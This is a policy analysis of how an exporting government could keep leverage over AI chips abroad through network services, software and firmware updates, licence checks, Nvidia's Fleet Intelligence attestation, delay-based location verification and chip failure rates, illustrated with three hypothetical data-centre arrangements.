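# Connectivity, software updates and managed services as means of controlling AI chips after export

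## What a government can still withhold after AI chips are exported

Governments control the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips mainly by deciding who may buy them. After the chips are installed in a foreign data centre, suppliers usually continue to provide it with a network connection, software updates, repairs, licences and, in many cases, management of the whole site. Service denial means withdrawing one of these post-export services, by government order or under government pressure, to limit the use of the chips.

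Being able to withhold a service after export appeals to governments because they have much less control over chips once they ship. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists excludability among the properties that make computing hardware governable. Governments can keep people from getting chips because chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Most of that advantage is lost on delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the licence requirements on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China as difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are there. If an exporting government could later deny an essential service, it could allow the sale and still have some influence afterwards.

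The United States is the main case because American companies supply most of the hardware and manage much of it. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors in data centres at about 90 percent, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in the global cloud market at 66 percent. In this section, "exported compute" means AI chips located outside the exporting country, together with the servers and data centres that house them, and the "host country" is the country where they are located.

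### The parts of an AI data centre

The expensive part is the accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to render images. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. A fast internal network joins the servers into a cluster, which can work on one task as a single machine. The building provides power and cooling. A separate external connection lets users reach the cluster and carries data and instructions in and out.

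Several layers of software sit on top of the chip. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the device itself. The driver lets a computer use the chip, and libraries of ready-made code sit above the driver. Nvidia's libraries are part of a platform named CUDA. Large installations also have a control plane, the cloud management software that checks identities, starts and stops machines and assigns work. The operator is the company that runs the installation day to day. It holds the administrator credentials, the passwords and keys that give command of the machines, and may not be the company that owns the machines.

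Accelerators, servers and cables arrive once, but they break, so the buyer still needs repairs and spare parts. The manufacturer supplies a first copy of the firmware, drivers and libraries, then publishes new versions that fix faults and support newer programs. If the new versions stop coming, the first copy stays on the machine, so losing updates is much less serious than losing the software.

A data centre's operator can install the control plane on its own servers on site, or manage the site through a system that a cloud company runs in another country. In the second case, an essential part of the data centre stays abroad, and the site can use it only for as long as the cloud company provides it.

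A country with AI chips on its own territory can still depend on foreign suppliers in many ways. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed framework for running AI models on distributed machines, lists some dependencies that may remain: foreign model repositories, remote authentication (an outside check that a user or machine is genuine), the availability of the control plane, software updates, custody of encryption keys, and payment systems. Losing some of these would cause problems much sooner than losing others. A failed authentication check can lock users out the same day, while a cluster may run for months on an old driver without noticeable trouble.

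### Service denial and its neighbours

A recent case involving AI models, not chips, shows the simplest form of service denial. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Those customers only had access to a service. It is much less obvious what a supplier could switch off when a customer has bought accelerators and keeps them in its own country.

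People often confuse denying service with refusing future sales. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests that the United States could make continued access to American chips conditional on commitments from the Gulf states. This leverage over future purchases can influence a host country that plans to expand, even if its existing cluster needs nothing from abroad, but it does not stop the installed chips from working. Similarly, withdrawing an export licence before all the chips have shipped blocks only the remaining deliveries.

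Unlike software updates and managed services, a disabling feature built into the chip travels with the hardware. Congress has considered a more modest measure. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), the Chip Security Act would direct the government to require location tracking on exported advanced chips. Tracking doesn't disable a chip, but it could help a government decide when to act by other means. Time-limited authorisation falls between a built-in feature and a service. The chip works fully only while it holds a permit that needs regular renewal, so the manufacturer deliberately makes it depend on a continuing service that it wouldn't otherwise need.

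Seizure and destruction act on the machines themselves. Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were attacked in March 2026, during the war with Iran. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that in September Amazon said it could not restore resources and data held only in one of its zones there. Destroying a server is permanent, whereas a supplier can resume a service it has withdrawn. Seizure is mostly an option for the host country, whose police can enter the building. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility of Gulf states trying to take control of the chips if AI became important enough to them. An exporter with no presence on the ground would then have to work out which services the new possessor still needed.

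### The argument in four premises

The claim that an exporting government can keep control of exported compute by being able to deny essential services later depends on four premises:

1. Dependence: the installation needs a service that continues after delivery.
2. Withdrawal: a supplier within the government's reach can stop that service, and the user would be slow to replace it.
3. Authority: the government can lawfully make the supplier stop.
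4. Willingness: the government would do it, and the host country believes so.

The idea that exporting chips keeps buyers dependent has drawn the most direct criticism. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators, whose maker has no say in what the owner powers with them, unlike a power company, which controls supply and price for as long as the customer wants electricity. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* similarly objects to a popular comparison with 5G mobile networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use its software, but AI chips are general-purpose machines, and American companies cannot control what customers do with them after the sale.

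Egan gives two reasons to expect more dependence than this. The supplier of a 5G network keeps privileged access to it, and a computing site takes so much investment that most countries and companies will be reluctant to change suppliers later. The second reason describes lock-in, which is not quite what the premise requires. A country may find it ruinously expensive to replace its American accelerators and still be able to run the ones it has without American help. The premise requires that the machines stop, or do less, when somebody abroad stops doing something. Otherwise there is nothing to withdraw, and the other three premises are irrelevant. The generator comparison is also a better fit for a chip that is sold outright than for one that a foreign company manages, and Just Security itself recommends renting out cloud computing as a way to retain influence.

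Finance is the usual model for Withdrawal. Egan recounts that in 2012 the United States used its influence over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, to have Iranian banks disconnected. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) named this the chokepoint effect, in which a state with jurisdiction over a network's central points, and with suitable institutions at home, can shut adversaries out of the network. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, so a government's influence can extend to foreign suppliers. The comparison is weaker for users, because a bank cut off from SWIFT cannot send messages through it, while a cluster of AI chips that loses one of its services may well keep computing.

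The effect of a withdrawal also depends on substitution time, which is how long the user needs to replace the lost service. Suppose a cluster can run for *g* weeks without the service before its output suffers, and the operator needs *s* weeks to arrange a replacement. The disruption then lasts *s* − *g* weeks, or zero if *s* is smaller than *g*. As a hypothetical example, withdrawing an authentication service that the site can do without for one week and replace in nine would cause eight weeks of disruption. Withdrawing a source of updates that the site can do without for forty weeks and replace in thirty would cause none, although the operator would still have to pay for the replacement. A host that expects a withdrawal can start looking for a replacement beforehand, which shortens *s*. Withdrawal can therefore fail because the supplier is out of reach or because the user replaces the service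 quickly enough that losing it causes only inconvenience and expense.

There is some evidence that even large substitutions are possible. Just Security points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began on Nvidia's GPUs and later moved much of their work to chips from Amazon and Google. They had willing suppliers and no deadline, which made the move much easier than it would be after a cut-off.

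*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that a government with a claim of jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. An exporting government has the most control over suppliers at home, but it still needs a law that covers the service. American export law was developed for goods, software and technology that cross borders. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, before a November 2026 rule that reaches further, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to them. Without legal authority, a government can still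 ask a company to withhold a service, and the company may well agree, particularly if it wants other favours, but it can also refuse.

A government's willingness to deny service can differ from what the host believes about it. The June 2026 order is evidence that Washington will accept a sudden loss of service for allied customers. It is weaker evidence of what Washington would do in a dispute with one particular host, because the order demanded licences for all foreign users and the worldwide shutdown was the company's way of complying. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the largest American cloud companies. Denial could hurt those companies too, so a host country may conclude that Washington would avoid it. If the government would act but the host doubts it, the threat will not deter a breach, although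 denial can still interrupt the machines afterwards. A threat that the government would never carry out can deter a host that believes it, but only until a host tests it.

Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate confidence in each does not justify much confidence in the conclusion. Four independent premises, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, would all be true only about 41 percent of the time. These premises are hardly independent, and they are matters of degree, but the calculation shows why it is risky to check one or two and assume the rest. The premises also have to hold for the same service. Washington gains nothing if a cluster depends on a local electricity company outside its control and gets only dispensable updates from the American supplier it can command.

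### Three imaginary installations

What a government can still withhold after export depends largely on who owns the machines and who runs them. Three hypothetical installations, all in a host country outside the United States, illustrate the different arrangements. Each has 35,000 accelerators and draws about 100 megawatts, close to the average demand of 80,000 American homes. The chip count comes from the approvals in the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which let one company in each country buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

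The power figure comes from Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which estimates that 35,000 such chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. That estimate of power use is rather high. Plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi allowed for up to 2.5 million chips of a related model, or two kilowatts each, and at that rate 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts. The difference does not affect the analysis below.

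| Installation | Owner of the accelerators | Operator | Building and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Host country's company | The same company | The same company |
| B | Host country's company | US cloud company | Host country's company |
| C | US company | The same US company | Local landlord |

In A, local engineers hold the administrator credentials and run the control plane inside the building, while American suppliers still provide new software versions and replacement parts. In B, the owner has the same legal title to the chips as in A, but an American company holds the credentials and manages the site through its own control plane. In C, a colocation arrangement, the tenant rents space, power and cooling for machines it owns, so the accelerators leave the United States without passing to a foreign owner. All three use ordinary commercial accelerators with no built-in means of remote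 disabling, and in all three the host government can send people into the building.

Real companies divide the work in similar ways. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that the Emirati group G42 has one arm, Khazna, that provides colocation and another, Core42, that operates GPUs, and that Microsoft is the group's biggest customer. The same group can be the landlord at one site and the operator at another, so you can't reliably tell who holds the credentials from the name on the building.

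## Network connection and what stops without it

An AI cluster can compute without an internet connection. A training job, which produces a model by repeatedly adjusting it on a large body of data, usually reads that data from storage in the same building. At some sites, though, a new job cannot begin until instructions and approvals arrive over the outside connection, so a foreign supplier that provides them can stop new jobs by no longer responding.

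### What a cluster uses the connection for

The table lists the main uses, and what happens if a site loses only that one.

| Use | Jobs already running | New jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' access | Continue, but outside users cannot reach them | Local users can still start them |
| Identity checks | Continue until a login or certificate expires | Cannot start if the checking service is abroad |
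| Control plane | Continue until something needs restarting | Cannot start if the control plane is abroad |
| Licence check-in | Continue until the licence lapses | Licensed software may refuse to start after that |
| Telemetry | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Attestation | Usually no visible effect | Cannot start if the operator requires a fresh pass |
| Downloads | No effect if the files are on site | Fail only if they need a missing file |

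A network cut does its quickest commercial damage by blocking customers' access. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, stops when requests stop arriving, so a cluster that serves users abroad goes idle almost immediately even though its machines still work. If the cut affected only international links, a cluster training a model for a local laboratory would carry on, and so would one serving government offices over a domestic network.

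Identity checks fail more gradually. After a successful login, an identity service usually issues a token, a pass that other programs accept for a fixed time without contacting the service again, so users who have already logged in can keep working until their tokens expire. Machines identify one another with certificates, which often last for months, and an operator that issues its own certificates can renew them on site.

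The control plane does none of the computation, so machines it has already started keep running without it. But nobody can start another machine, move a job or change who has access. In a large training run with thousands of accelerators, parts fail often, and the operator then restarts the job from its last saved state. If restarting requires a control plane in another country, the first serious fault after the connection is cut ends the run.

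Some commercial programs have to renew their licences periodically through a licence server, but operators can often keep that server in their own building. Nvidia's ordinary driver and the CUDA libraries run without any licence check-in.

Losing access to downloads mainly affects operators who haven't prepared. A program that fetches a component from a public repository every time it starts will fail the next time it starts after the connection is cut. The usual remedy is a mirror, a local copy of the repository. An operator can build one easily while the connection works, but after a cut has to bring the files in on disks.

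Telemetry and attestation mostly send information out of a site, so the site can lose both without its users noticing. Outside monitors, however, would no longer receive that information.

### Fleet Intelligence and remote attestation

Telemetry is the stream of readings that a machine sends about its own condition. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects such readings from customers' data centres and combines them with attestation, a cryptographic proof by a chip of its identity and of the firmware it is running. The service is free to owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia's technical introduction describes a process with five steps:

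1. The operator installs an agent, a small program, on each GPU server and enrols it with the service.
2. The agent reads the condition of the server and its GPUs and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. For an integrity check, the agent obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. A certificate on the device, which traces back to Nvidia, serves to sign them, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
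4. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates whenever it builds a version of the firmware.
5. The Remote Attestation Service returns a pass or a fail, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand.

According to the agent's documentation (Nvidia, 2026), the readings cover power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory, errors, driver versions and network use. Someone with access to them could tell whether a cluster was busy or idle, but the readings don't include the customer's data or models.

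A pass means that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware Nvidia recognises. It does not show where the GPU is, as *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need an authorising radio signal, points out. It also does not show who is using the GPU or for what.

A failed check doesn't stop anything, because the agent is read-only and can report on the machine's settings but not change them. When Nvidia first announced the service, it called the software optional and said that its GPUs contain no kill switches, a position it has also argued at length in public. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so older Hopper chips, including the H200s that the US government has licensed for sale to China, get only the monitoring.

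The operator can also end the reporting. Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, lists one command that stops the program and another that removes its enrolment, after which it sends nothing to Nvidia. An offline mode, for sites without a connection, writes the readings to local files. The GPUs keep computing in all these cases.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would start requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly three installations the size of A. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia set no date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalty for ignoring it. If a neocloud switched off the agent, its machines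 would still work, and the most likely punishment is that Nvidia would refuse its next order.

A site that cannot reach the Remote Attestation Service can still do part of the check itself. Intel, which runs its own verification service, offers a local verifier that replaces the live request to Nvidia. The verifier still depends on Nvidia for the reference values and to confirm that certificates remain valid. A fully isolated site would therefore have to use saved copies, which go out of date when the firmware changes.

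Losing attestation can block work in one arrangement, confidential computing, where a customer encrypts its data and releases the key only to a GPU that has just passed an attestation check. If the check cannot run, the key is not released and the job does not start. However, the customer or the operator sets this condition, and an operator can drop it to keep its own jobs running.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

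Nvidia's November announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying the location and identity of chips, but does not explain how auditors would verify location. According to the manual, an operator can enter a "compute zone" for each machine, but can also overwrite that label, so it does not prove where the machine is. Before the release, an Nvidia official said that the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

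In this method, a landmark server, which is a computer in a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature prevents a machine closer to the server from answering in the chip's place. That machine could relay the number to the real chip, but relaying it would add to the delay.

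Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that going each way, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*d* = 200 × *T* / 2

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and both the network equipment and the chip itself add delay. If the server's owner knows that signing takes at least 4 milliseconds, at most 6 milliseconds are left for travel, and the limit falls to about 600 km.

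An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) likewise says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can rule out that the chip is further away than it should be.

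How useful this is depends on how close the nearest restricted country is. Suppose a landmark server in Dubai gets a reply after 10 milliseconds from a chip bought by an Emirati company. The chip cannot be in China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but it could be in Iran, whose coast is about 150 km from Dubai. To exclude Iran with that one server, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds. Several servers in different places narrow down the location further, because the chip has to be within the distance implied by each server's reply time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies users near the borders of restricted countries as the case that needs unusual accuracy, and treats converting delay into distance and combining several servers as technical problems.

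Converting reply times into distances is difficult because real networks are much slower than light in fibre, and by varying amounts. A verifier can get tighter estimates by assuming typical internet speeds, but this makes cheating easier. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that an owner could use dark fibre, a private line that avoids congestion and indirect routing, to make a distant chip reply as quickly as a nearby one on the public internet. Assuming the speed of light in fibre instead would prevent most of this cheating. However, radio waves travel through air faster still, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip using a radio link could meet the 10-millisecond limit from up to 1,500 km away.

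Delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, according to IAPS. Satellite positioning is usually accurate to within 100 metres, but the signals may not reach inside a data centre, and a device costing about $200 can fake them. A coarse method that is hard to fake is more useful for checking whether a chip is in the right part of the world.

It also appears to be affordable, although estimates vary. IAPS expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The difference may matter little in practice, because a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers in Google's existing cloud. Both sums are small compared with the price of the chips in a single large data centre.

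### What a missed reply proves

A missed reply shows only that no valid answer arrived in time. The chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or the operator may have turned it off, changed a firewall setting or taken the server out for repair. IAPS treats chips that stop reporting as suspicious. It also recommends investigating when a chip's usual response delay suddenly changes, but notes that new network routes can also change the delay.

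A chip's failure to reply for one day is weak evidence that it has been smuggled. Suppose that smugglers have removed 100 of the 35,000 chips at a site, and that on a given day 1 percent of the rest fail to reply for ordinary reasons. About 449 chips then fail to reply, and only 22 percent of them are missing. If the ordinary faults clear up within a week and the same 100 chips still do not reply, the evidence against the owner is much stronger. If all 35,000 stop replying at once, that suggests a broken cable or a deliberate disconnection more than theft.

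Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend using delay checks first and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. They warn that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage and not yet plugged in. Physical visits can also fail, because a dummy server that cannot sign a challenge can still fool a visitor who reads labels. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors alleged that the conspirators staged non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers attached, to replace machines already sent to China.

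Avellar and Grunewald present all these methods as ways to detect violations, after which a government still has to investigate and act.

### Clouds built to run disconnected

Cloud companies sell products that run on a customer's own premises, and these differ greatly in how much they need a network connection. With Outposts, Amazon installs its own servers at the customer's site but manages them from one of its cloud regions. If the link fails, machines that are already running continue and local users can still reach them, but nobody can start or stop a machine through Amazon's interface until the link returns.

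Azure Local is Microsoft's software for running part of its Azure cloud on a customer's servers. In 2025 Microsoft required the standard version to synchronise with Azure at least once every 30 days. If it missed the deadline, existing virtual machines (software-defined computers that share the physical servers) kept running, but the customer could not create new ones until the site reconnected. Microsoft has also developed a disconnected version with a control plane on site.

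Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is designed to run with no connection to Google's cloud or the public internet, so it has no deadline for contacting Google. Identity checks, the control plane and the other management services run inside the customer's facility, and staff bring in updates by hand.

The time a site can go without a service before its output suffers, *g*, depends on the design. For starting new machines, *g* is zero with Outposts and about four weeks with the standard version of Azure Local. If a customer using that version needed 20 weeks to move to another control plane, it would be unable to start new machines for about 16 of those weeks, though existing machines would keep working. Losing the connection causes no such disruption with Google's air-gapped product.

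A customer might not be able to switch quickly from a remote control plane to a local one, and a local one built for racks of ordinary servers might not be able to manage 35,000 accelerators. An air gap also doesn't determine who holds the administrator credentials. A foreign company's engineers can run a disconnected site from inside the building, and the company can order them to stop.

### Cutting the connection at A, B and C

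Suppose that all outside links to the three imaginary installations fail on the same day.

At A, where a local company owns and runs everything, training jobs continue and the engineers can start new ones, because the control plane and the credentials are on site. The company can no longer serve remote customers or download anything. If it has kept local copies of its software, and its identity and licence servers are also on site, the cluster can keep doing local work until ageing software and broken parts cause problems, which takes much longer.

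Suppose that the American operator runs B from a control plane in another country. If the connection is lost, jobs already running continue until they finish or crash, and then the accelerators go idle group by group. The owner has physical access to every machine, but without the credentials it would have to erase the servers and install a new control plane. If the operator had chosen local management, its engineers on site could keep B running almost as well as A.

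C is managed from abroad in the same way and behaves like B, but different parties bear the losses. The American company can no longer sell the computing power of its own machines, and the landlord keeps supplying electricity and cooling to hardware it has no right to use.

A total cut is an extreme case, and an exporting government would seldom carry it out, because local telecommunications companies usually run the last stretch of cable into a data centre and take orders from the host government. Washington could more realistically have American companies refuse to serve a particular customer, which would leave the rest of the internet working. At A the engineers could still serve foreign customers, download free software from elsewhere and look for new suppliers online. At B a refusal by the operator would stop new jobs just as a total cut would, and the operator could also use the working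 link to shut down jobs already running.

The host government can disconnect a site at any time, and might first have engineers copy the software repositories, move identity checks on site and warn users abroad. If it disconnects A, it gives up foreign customers but stops all telemetry, attestation and replies to landmark servers. At B and C, disconnecting would also prevent the American company from sending a shutdown command, but the host would then have to run machines whose credentials it doesn't hold.

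Banks, laboratories and armed forces isolate computers for their own security, so a disconnected site is not necessarily breaking any rule. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the proposed Chip Security Act, points out that the bill would accept periodic on-site audits instead of electronic replies, so that air-gapped data centres could comply. An exporter relying on these audits needs the host to let the auditors in.

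## Software updates, repair and how a cut-off cluster ages

Once American suppliers stop dealing with a locally run cluster such as installation A, its engineers have only the software and spare parts they already hold to run and repair it. The software becomes outdated and the parts run out, but only after months or years.

### Drivers, CUDA and signed firmware

Programmers build applications for Nvidia's GPUs with the CUDA toolkit, and the driver runs them. The firmware beneath the driver includes code for a small management processor on the GPU. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, that code comes in the same package as the driver, so an operator that saves a copy of the package has both.

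Other developers can replace some of these layers. The main frameworks for building AI models are open source, so anyone can adapt them to an older version of CUDA, and Linux programmers are writing an open driver for Nvidia's GPUs. But only Nvidia can issue firmware for its recent chips, because the chips reject any firmware that it has not signed. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts:

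1. When the power comes on, a security processor inside the GPU runs code from permanent memory that nobody can alter.
2. The driver tells this processor where to find the next piece of firmware, and sends a signature and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) with it.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the firmware.
4. That firmware checks and starts the code for the management processor.

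The GPU never contacts Nvidia, and the date makes no difference, so firmware that starts today should still start in ten years. A manufacturer could design firmware that stops unless somebody renews it, but Nvidia's standard firmware does not require renewal. Signing does prevent a cut-off operator from fixing firmware faults, even if its engineers know how, because the chip would not run their version.

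Nvidia regularly ends support for old products, with effects similar to those of a cut-off. CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, cannot build programs for three older generations of GPU, the latest of which dates from 2017. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, those GPUs will not suddenly stop working, and existing programs will continue to run. Nvidia also sets end dates for driver branches, which are separate lines of releases. Its *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 for R580, a long-term branch, and March 2027 for the shorter-lived R595. After a branch's end date, Nvidia issues no more fixes for it, but drivers already installed work as before.

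### Fixes, new models and help with faults

An operator cut off from its suppliers loses security fixes, support for new models and frameworks, help with faults, and replacement parts. It would feel these losses at different times.

Missing security fixes are the first problem for a cut-off cluster, because researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws. The R580 branch dates from mid-2025, and its release notes had reached version 10 by the 15 June 2026 update (Nvidia, 2026), which suggests roughly monthly updates.

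Support for new models and frameworks lasts much longer. A new framework release may use a newer version of CUDA than the one the installed driver came with. According to Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, the release will usually still run on the old driver, with some limits, if both versions belong to the same major series, such as CUDA 13. If the release uses a later series, the operator needs an extra compatibility package from Nvidia. CUDA 12 came out in December 2022 and CUDA 13 in August 2025, so a series can last more than two and a half years. After that, engineers could rebuild open-source frameworks with the old toolkit. The work is skilled and tedious, but a national laboratory could do it. A new model may run slowly at first because nobody has tuned it for the old software.

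Help with faults matters most while the hardware is new. *TrainMover* (2024), which proposes a system for keeping training jobs running through interruptions, notes that specialised training hardware uses the latest techniques and so needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and driver updates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such bug in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, where a firmware fault switched storage drives into read-only mode. The category of faults that included these drives and some GPU errors caused 18 percent of interruptions, though it had been negligible in an earlier version of the job. Meta's software detected the affected servers and removed them. A site cut off from the drive's maker could do the same, but would keep losing drives until it found another supplier.

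A skilled operator can do much of the diagnosis without help. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits fell from the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's job to the fourth most common after engineers dealt with particular failure modes and isolated faulty chips more aggressively. Other problems took even Meta's staff up to several days to trace. An operator cut off a month after delivery is therefore worse off than one cut off after two years, which has a well-tested version of the software and engineers who know its quirks.

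### Nvidia software that checks a licence

Some Nvidia software does slow down or stop without a licence. Nvidia's virtual GPU products let several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and each virtual machine has to obtain a licence when it starts. Virtual GPUs for AI work are part of AI Enterprise, a paid package of software and support. The table combines the current rules in Nvidia's *Licensing* with 2024 release notes that cover "bare metal" servers, which are physical servers without virtual machines.

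| How the site uses its GPUs | What happens without a valid licence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driver and CUDA on bare metal | Computing continues |
| AI Enterprise software on bare metal with the data-centre driver | Installed software still runs, but its use breaches the contract |
| Virtual GPU that never obtained a licence | Full speed for 20 minutes, then an idle level |
| Virtual GPU that loses contact with its licence server | Full speed for 7 days by default, then reduced performance |

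The rules for an older family of virtual GPU products, aimed mainly at graphics, are stricter. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that unlicensed machines using these products run CUDA programs more slowly after 20 minutes and cannot run them at all after 24 hours.

Nvidia says that a licence server in the customer's building has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator has to download a licence file and load it by hand. For recent versions, the file is valid for three years from the download date. Machines on isolated networks can also use a licence stored in a local file.

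If a site relies on Nvidia's online licence server, *g* (the time it can run without the service) is one week. With a local server and a fresh licence file, it is about 156 weeks. Within those 156 weeks the operator could rebuild its servers to use whole GPUs with the ordinary driver, which might take a few weeks. It would lose a convenient way of dividing chips among customers, but a large training job uses whole GPUs anyway.

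When an AI Enterprise subscription ends, the customer also loses patches, new versions and direct access to Nvidia's support engineers. Nvidia sells a perpetual licence too, with five years of support. Large clusters mostly use the ordinary driver on bare metal, so Washington could do little to A by having Nvidia refuse licences.

### The comparison with 5G

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and others have compared chip exports with Huawei's sales of 5G networks. Sceptics object that AI chips, unlike 5G equipment, do not come tied to their software. As evidence, AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 AI models on American hardware in 2024, using chips they had bought to build rivals to American models.

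The best answer to this objection is that chips and software are tied together at a lower level than the sceptics consider. A GPU's driver and firmware are the nearest equivalent to the software in a 5G base station, and only Nvidia can sign that firmware. The Chinese developers could choose their own models but still needed Nvidia's software to train them on Nvidia's chips.

But that tie gives the supplier little control over a machine that already works, because the buyer depends on Nvidia for new firmware but can keep using the current version. A mobile operator is in a weaker position if the supplier also helps to run its network, and a cloud customer is in a weaker one still. AI Frontiers discusses a proposal along these lines from Dean Ball, the main author of a 2025 executive order on exporting American AI. Ball suggests that American AI developers work with hardware suppliers and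 data-centre operators to build infrastructure abroad and run AI services on it. A host would then depend on an American company every day, though mainly because that company managed the site.

### The trouble with withholding security fixes

Withholding security fixes can harm the exporter as well as the host. When Nvidia fixes a flaw, it publishes a notice telling customers to update, so a cluster that cannot get the fix has a weakness that attackers can look up. If the cluster holds a valuable model, perhaps one that belongs to an American developer, spies from a third country could use the flaw to steal it. The exporter's intelligence agencies might also find the machines easier to enter, but other attackers could use the same flaw.

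An air-gapped site suffers less from missing patches because an attacker cannot reach it over the internet. The attacker would need an insider or an infected file on a portable disk, which is how the Stuxnet worm is thought to have reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Withholding patches therefore puts the most pressure on commercial clouds with many outside users and the least on an isolated military cluster, which would probably worry the exporter most.

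The United States faced a similar problem with Huawei. In May 2019 it restricted American exports to the company but issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep supporting existing networks and phones, including with security updates. The licence lasted until August 2020. A government could treat AI clusters the same way, allowing security fixes while refusing support for new features. This would not require a new kind of product, because Nvidia already maintains long-term driver branches that get mainly fixes and performance improvements.

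A cut-off operator might still obtain the fixes. Nvidia offers its standard drivers for public download, so a customer in another country could pass on a copy, regardless of the legal rules on published software. The signature even helps the recipient, because the GPU will reject firmware altered in transit. The operator would still have to trust the parts of the package that the GPU does not check.

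An operator may also hesitate to install an update it has obtained. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that customers using its confidential-computing features on certain Hopper systems cannot go back to older firmware after installing version 1.8.0 or later. A host country that feared a hostile update would want to test each version on a few spare machines first, leaving the rest of the cluster without the fix during testing.

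### How quickly accelerators fail

Broken accelerators limit a cut-off cluster more definitely than old software does, because the operator can copy a driver as often as it likes but cannot make an Nvidia GPU. Manufacturers also build the memory into the same package as the processor, so a serious fault in either usually means replacing the whole module.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. The number of these faults per GPU per year is

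(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. The paper isn't quite consistent, because the percentages it prints beside these counts imply about 198 faults, which would make the rate 8 percent. Including every kind of GPU problem, which together caused 58.7 percent of the interruptions, raises the rate to 10 percent.

Suppose that 9 percent of A's accelerators fail for good each year, and that A cannot replace any of them. The number left after *t* years is

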